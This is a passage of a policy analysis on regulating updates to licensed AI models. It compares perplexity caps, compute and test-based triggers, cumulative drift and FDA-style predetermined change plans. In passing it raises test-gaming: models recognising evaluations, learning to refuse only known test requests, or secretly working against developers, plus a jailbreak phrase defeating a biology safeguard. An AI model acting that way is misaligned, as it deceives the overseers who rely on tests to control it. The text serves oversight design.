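Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can deliberately raise a model's perplexity while barely affecting its capabilities. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. A less obvious version would also work. If one token in a hundred contained a Z, and the model gave each of these a probability of 10^-20, its average loss would rise by about 0.45 and its perplexity by more than half. The model could still write excellent code that didn't need a Z.

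The third problem is that capping only pre-training would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already listed as a difficulty that his proposal neglects later training, so he and Kaplan disagree less than it might seem. Kaplan wants to add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

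Larsen and colleagues support a limit even in its simple form. They think it is harder to game than a requirement to write a viable safety case, because it uses a concrete measurement, and that auditors could spot the cruder tricks by reading the training code and data. But they also think current pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They add that companies would keep discovering better methods under the limit without using them, and could catch up very quickly if it were lifted or broken.

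Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models (plausibly 35 to 75 percent as fast). If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might progress faster than that, since a cap would give them a strong reason to concentrate on later training.

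The proposal has a more basic limitation for change control, because the perplexity of the pre-trained model stays the same when a developer fine-tunes it, rewrites its prompt, gives it new tools or lets it think longer. The invented model could go from 6 hacking tasks to 14 with no change in perplexity.

### Inputs against effects

The table shows whether each of the five kinds of change meets each trigger. "Maybe" means the answer depends on how large the developer judges the effect to be.

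| Trigger | Fine-tuning | Distillation | System prompt | Tools and scaffolding | Inference-time compute | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification (high-risk systems) | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Assess the system again |
| EU one-third rule (other companies' changes) | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | No | Take on a provider's duties |
| EU code of practice | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Reassess and report before launch |
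| California SB 53 | Maybe | Maybe | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Publish a report |
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | Within six months | Unlikely | Within six months | Within six months | Within six months | Test |
| OpenAI, 2025 policy | Maybe | Maybe | Unlikely | Maybe | Maybe | Test and review safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 policy | Maybe | Maybe | Unlikely | Maybe | Maybe | Assess risk again |
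| Perplexity limit (proposed) | No | Rarely | No | No | No | Stop until a milestone |

None of the triggers that cover most kinds of change requires a regulator's consent, and the only one that would make a developer stop applies to almost none of those changes.

A developer knows before it starts work whether a change will meet an input trigger. It can add up its computing from its own records with little noise, and an auditor can check the total. The model can't influence the result by recognising a test. Lawmakers like compute thresholds for these reasons, and the thresholds work tolerably well for deciding which companies a law should cover.

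Triggers based on training compute work badly for updates because an update's danger depends little on how much compute it uses. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of insecure code misaligned GPT-4o, and three lines of instructions led Grok to post antisemitic content in July 2025.

Even as a measure of ability, compute becomes less reliable over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Perplexity is both a result of the first stage of training and an input to everything after it.

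Effect triggers measure something much closer to what a regulator cares about. A rise from 6 hacking tasks solved to 14 matters regardless of whether it came from new weights, a new tool or a bigger budget. But the developer has to run the tests, the results are noisy, and a test can't show further improvement once a model solves every task in it. The title of METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

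The two kinds of trigger serve different purposes, much as screening and the 50.59 evaluation do at a reactor. An input can determine when a developer tests, since measuring it requires no judgement about the result, and the test can then determine whether to apply for consent. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, compute or the calendar triggered the tests, and the results determined the safeguards. The compute figure was probably less useful than the calendar, which would also have led to testing of prompts and scaffolding that had built up gradually, even if nobody thought any single addition worth testing.

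Six months now looks too long between tests. OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped between July and September 2026, and a developer that tested in June could have missed a similar gain until December.

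## Many small updates and change plans approved in advance

A developer that updates a model every week makes 52 changes a year. Each may be too small to need the regulator's consent, but together they can make the model very different from the one the regulator accepted. Nuclear and offshore operators have the same problem, though they make changes less often, and their regulators have partial remedies for it. The US medical regulator goes further by letting a manufacturer get permission for a series of updates before making any of them.

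### A baseline that moves

Under paragraph (c)(3) of section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, engineers compare each new change with the plant as the earlier ones left it. Two modifications that are each harmless in the original plant can interfere with each other, and engineers would miss that if they compared each one only with the original plant. But the rule also means that every change gets a fresh allowance.

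Suppose an AI rule let a developer raise some risk by up to 5 percent with each update without consent. Twenty updates that each used the full allowance would multiply the risk by 1.05^20, or about 2.65. A year of weekly updates would multiply it by 1.05^52, or about 12.6.

That is the worst case. If each update were as likely to lower the risk by that much as to raise it, the effects would mostly cancel out, and after a year the risk would usually be within a factor of about 1.4 of where it started. But updates aren't random. A reward for pleasing users, like the one that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, pushes every update in the same direction.

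Testing each version against the previous one would not reveal the drift. Suppose the invented model answers 5 in 1,000 dangerous biology requests, and an update raises the true rate by 5 percent, to 5.25 in 1,000. The developer would need to test each version on about 1.3 million requests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. After twenty such updates, the rate would be about 13 in 1,000, and roughly 2,100 requests per version would be enough to distinguish the latest model from the original.

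Medical statisticians call this kind of decline "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They scored each program on the share of sick patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update was acceptable if it improved one score and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

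In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised another by 1.25, with the two scores alternating between falling and rising. After two updates, both scores were 1.25 points lower, and after twenty, both would be 12.5 points lower, although every update was acceptable compared with the one before. A policy of comparing each update only with the latest approved version consistently allowed this decline.

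Comparing updates only with the original version also did badly in a simulation where the proposed programs improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The manufacturer could lose all the improvement, because the program was still acceptable compared with the original. Two policies controlled the decline by requiring each update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. However, comparing with the latest version gave the best average accuracy in the second simulation.

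For a consent rule, the original version matters most because it is the one the regulator accepted. Holding a developer to its best version as well would penalise it for improving. A developer that voluntarily cut its biology answers to 2 in 1,000 might then need consent to go back up to 4, so some developers would improve no more than they had to.

### Remedies at reactors and platforms

Australia's offshore trigger for a series of proposed modifications suits an operator with a five-year works programme, but a developer that decides on each update a week ahead might never have a series of proposals to assess. The Australian trigger for a significant rise in risk, whether in one step or several, would suit weekly updates better because it is based on what has already happened.

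Britain relies partly on scheduled reviews. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require an operator to thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years, even if it has changed nothing, and to send the regulator a summary of the results within 28 days. The regulator can also order a review at any time. Five years is much too long for AI, since a developer that updated its model weekly would make about 260 changes between reviews. Every three months would be more reasonable.

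American operators that use risk figures to support an application for a change must track the running total of added risk under Regulatory Guide 1.174. Ten changes that each added 0.9 in a million per year to the core damage frequency would each count as "very small", but together they would add 9 in a million, close to the top of the "small" range. In explaining its proposal to allow risk figures in 50.59, the NRC discusses the effect of one change at a time and does not mention a running total.

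An AI developer that keeps the original weights, prompt and scaffolding can measure cumulative change directly by running the same tests on the licensed model and the current one. A nuclear operator has to add up the calculated effects of its changes because it cannot return the plant to an earlier state for comparison.

### Evidence of drift in AI models

A model family can become more or less safe from one major version to the next. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight releases from four families of models that accept both pictures and text. Attacks meant to draw out harmful answers became 8 percent more successful against the GPT models and 10 percent more successful against the Claude models, which were still the least harmful overall. They became less successful against the Pixtral and Qwen models. Text-only attacks on the GPT models succeeded less often, while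 attacks that used pictures succeeded 18 percent more often, so anyone who tested only with text would have concluded that those models had become safer.

It is harder to show that a model has changed when its name has not. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how an evaluator model shapes agents that adapt to its feedback. The evaluator was a version of GPT-4o with a fixed date in its name. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, since the protocol and the model's identifier had not changed. This is only one case, and a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros.

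In its manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests a silent change to the infrastructure, but models often give different answers to the same request, so chance could explain a single failure. Outsiders can't settle such cases without the developer's complete record of what was running each day.

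The choice of score also affects whether a developer notices drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmful advice made a model more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. A single overall score would not have shown this because only some of the measured traits changed.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler check, the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different type of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the matter to a person. It identifies requests worth reading but cannot detect answers that have become worse without changing type. Comparing consecutive versions also brings back the moving-baseline problem. If the response type changes for 1 percent of requests every week, the last version of the year could differ from the first on anywhere from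 0 to 52 percent of requests, depending on whether the same requests keep switching back and forth. Calculating the share against the original version as well would take little extra work.

### Medical devices with approved change plans

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally judged a medical device at one point in time and expected it to stay much the same. A manufacturer that later made a significant change had to apply again. This suited scalpels and scanners better than software that could keep learning from new patient data. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in advance, and in December 2022 Congress made this law.

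A predetermined change control plan is a three-part document that a manufacturer submits with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

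The manufacturer first describes the planned changes. The FDA advises it to list only a limited number, each specific enough to test. Typical examples are retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or extending use to a group of patients within the approved population. The manufacturer also has to state whether people or software will make the changes, how often, and whether every copy of the device will get the same changes.

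The developer then writes a protocol for each change, covering how it will collect and separate the data, retrain the model, test the result, release the update, and tell users. It must set the passing score in advance. The test data must be independent of the training data, so the software can't pass by memorizing the answers.

Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. The assessment covers the changes both individually and cumulatively, according to *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr.

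A plan cannot change the device's intended use. A manufacturer probably has to apply again before making a significant change that is outside the plan, or one that is in the plan but doesn't follow the protocol. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already there. If the older device has a change plan, the law requires them to compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. The FDA doesn't intend to recheck updates that followed the plan, but it wants a summary of them so that it knows the device's current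 state.

### Fibresolve

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from a chest scan. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes staff of the manufacturer, describes an update made under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the program uses version 1 when that information is missing.

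The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The two versions agreed on 96.7 percent of patients, and version 2 detected three more cases. The improvement could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. It required version 2 to meet the same statistical targets as the original device on both measures, and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. Version 2 stayed within that margin on both.

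A ten-point margin would be wide on its own for a program that detects 41 percent of cases, because a version that used all of it would miss about eight more of the 83 patients. The fixed targets give some further protection. Each new version is also compared with the one the FDA authorised, so the ten-point allowance doesn't start again with each update. Testing many versions on the same 300 patients would create a different problem, because the manufacturer would gradually learn which changes suited those patients.

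Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. All four elements that the researchers looked for were publicly reported for 72 percent of those plans. The researchers could not identify what deterred manufacturers from using them. There is little evidence yet about how devices perform after many planned updates, partly because, as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual decline in performance does not have to be reported to the FDA's adverse event database.

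### Plans in the AI Act and at the NRC

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. A change to a high-risk system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined it during the first conformity assessment and documented it, so the provider can make the change without repeating the assessment. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the act doesn't specify how much detail the provider has to give.

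That gap matters more in Europe than at the FDA, where officials read the plan and can refuse it. Most providers of high-risk systems in Europe assess themselves, so they also approve their own plans. A recruitment company could write that it will "retrain the model periodically to improve accuracy" and treat almost any retraining as planned. A regulator might later reject that reading, but only after the company had used the model on job applicants. A proposed reform of the EU's medical device rules would also introduce change plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that these plans would cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that manufacturers of innovative devices often cannot foresee them.

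The NRC's July 2026 proposal, which was not final by late October, includes another way to approve a process. A new section, 50.221, would let an operator set up a programme for checking its computer models of the plant. The programme would have to include verification (whether the software solves its equations correctly), validation (whether the results match measurements) and an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. The amount of checking would depend on the risk if the model is wrong. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a particular method of analysis, the operator could adopt a new version of that method without the NRC's consent if it met the programme's criteria.

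The NRC describes this as a move from reviewing each model to reviewing how an organisation decides that its models are credible, and cites the FDA's 2023 guidance on computer modelling as the leading example. It rejects a single programme for all methods because their physics and uncertainties differ too much. It expects new reactor types to benefit most, as their operators could improve their methods as data came in from the running plant.

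Applied to AI, this would let a developer replace an old capability test with a better one without asking the regulator. But the new test would be hard to validate. Engineers can check a model of water flow against a test rig with real pipes and pumps, but the only way to check a hacking test against the attacks an AI model would make possible is to let those attacks happen. A regulator could approve a developer's method for writing requests and counting answers, but it would have less reason to trust the developer's judgement that a new test predicts danger better than the old one.

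### A plan for the invented model

A change plan for the invented licensed model might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on customer-service conversations and corrected facts, and edits to the system prompt |
| Tests before each release | 7,000 biology requests, half kept from licensing and half new, plus 1,000 hacking tasks at the largest budget any customer can get, plus a check that the log records every tool call |
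| Limits | 10 in 1,000 biology requests and 10 in 100 hacking tasks, with 95 percent confidence that the true rates are lower |
| Comparison | The original licensed model, tested again each time on the same requests |
| Review | The developer sends all results to the regulator every three months |
| Withdrawal | Permission lapses if the developer skips a test, makes an unlisted change or releases a version that is over a limit |

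The new requests matter because a model could learn to refuse the old ones. The regulator could write the new requests itself and keep them from the developer until the day of the test. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on both a lasting test set and a fresh one.

Suppose the true rate of biology answers starts at 5 in 1,000 and rises by 5 percent with every weekly update. On 7,000 requests, the original model would answer about 35. Each update would add about two answers at first, while two tests of the same model commonly differ by about eight. A developer that compared each version only with the last could not tell this increase from random variation. Under the plan, a model fails if it answers more than about 56 of the 7,000 requests. The drifting model would probably be stopped within about ten updates, when its true rate was still around 8 in 1,000.

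The plan has a loophole, because the developer can keep testing new versions until one passes. A model whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a one-in-20 chance of passing. If the developer trained 52 such versions and tested each once, the chance that at least one would pass is 93 percent. Feng and colleagues address this by setting one error allowance for all the tests together. In their simulations, one policy limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a window of fifteen updates. Spread evenly, that is a chance of error of about 1.3 percent per update, instead of the usual 5. The plan should also require the developer to report its failures, since a regulator that received only passing results would not know how many versions had been tested.

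*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such statistical methods for stopping bio-creep assume the data stays the same over time. People who want dangerous answers change their wording whenever a model starts refusing, so a test from January may overstate how safe the model is in June.

Withdrawing permission would be easier than it is offshore. When the British regulator suspends a platform's safety case, the operator has to stop running the platform. An AI regulator could instead freeze the model at the last version that passed and require consent for every further change until the developer had fixed its process. Customers would keep their service, so the regulator would be less reluctant to use the power.

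### Models without a bounded use

Change plans work for medical devices partly because each device does one thing. Fibresolve is used to answer one question about one kind of scan, and surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7 percent of the test patients, which gave a reliable diagnosis to compare its output with. The FDA can require every update to stay within the intended use because that use can be stated in a sentence. People use a general chatbot to write code, discuss their illnesses and plan weddings, and no set of tests covers all of that. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that even a medical plan doesn't permit new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Weekly retraining comes close to unrestricted replacement.

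A plan for a general model could limit the dangers instead of the uses. The invented safety case contains three claims, about hacking, biology and tools, and the developer can test all three after any update, whatever its purpose. This answers much of the objection, as long as the regulator authorises the plan only for those claims and nobody presents it as approval of the model in general.

It leaves out harms that nobody listed. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would have passed all three tests, and so would a model that had picked up from its teacher a readiness to accept harm. The developer could reduce this gap by giving the original and current models a few thousand ordinary conversations and having staff read those where the two behave differently. This check is crude, but the April update changed the model's manner so much that staff reading them would very likely have noticed.

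The plan also has to list specific changes, because "general improvements" would cover everything. Nobody can yet predict the effect of even a narrow training run, so the regulator has to rely on tests more than the FDA does, and it can approve changes in advance only for claims that the tests can check reliably. The tests may be good enough for the hacking and biology claims. It would be a mistake to approve a plan in advance for the claim that the model isn't secretly working against its developer, because the model may recognise the test and nobody has a settled way to measure the result.

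### Urgent safety fixes

A plan written in advance can't describe how to fix a fault that nobody has found yet. Suppose users discover a phrase that makes the hypothetical model answer every biology request. The developer can block the phrase within an hour, but the block is a new filter that the plan doesn't list. If the developer has to wait for consent, the model stays dangerous while the regulator reviews the filter.

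In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a nuclear licensee depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications when the public's safety immediately requires it and no adequate action within the licence is apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. The licensee must notify the NRC as soon as practical, within an hour at most, and then submit a detailed written report.

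Britain allows for the same situation through a defence in court. An offshore operator that departed from its safety case can avoid conviction by proving that following it would not have been in the best interests of people's safety and that there was no time to revise it. The operator must also notify the regulator within 24 hours if it has had to take measures because one of its activities significantly raised the risk of a major accident. The American rule is easier on someone who has to decide quickly, because it establishes in advance that a reasonable departure is lawful.

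An emergency exception for AI could be narrower than the nuclear or offshore one, because a developer can usually go back to an earlier accepted model and a reactor crew has no equivalent option. In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt the night before it began restoring the old version. An emergency exception should allow that kind of stopgap. Under a nuclear-style rule, a named senior employee would have approved the edit, OpenAI would have told the regulator that night, and the exception would have ended once the accepted version was back.

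The exception would matter most when every accepted version has the fault, as with the phrase that defeats the biology safeguard. The developer should then be free to add a filter, withdraw a tool or switch off a feature at once, because these only take something away from the user. Retraining, however, alters everything the model does, so a repair for biology could make the model worse at refusing to help with hacking. The developer could release a retrained model under the exception only if restrictions were not enough, and would have to run the full set of tests within days.

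Companies would be tempted to call ordinary updates safety fixes, since nearly any update improves safety in some way. Nuclear operators have less opportunity to do this because their exception covers only immediate emergencies and they must notify the NRC within an hour. A developer that used the exception every week would be telling the regulator each time that its licensed model was dangerous.
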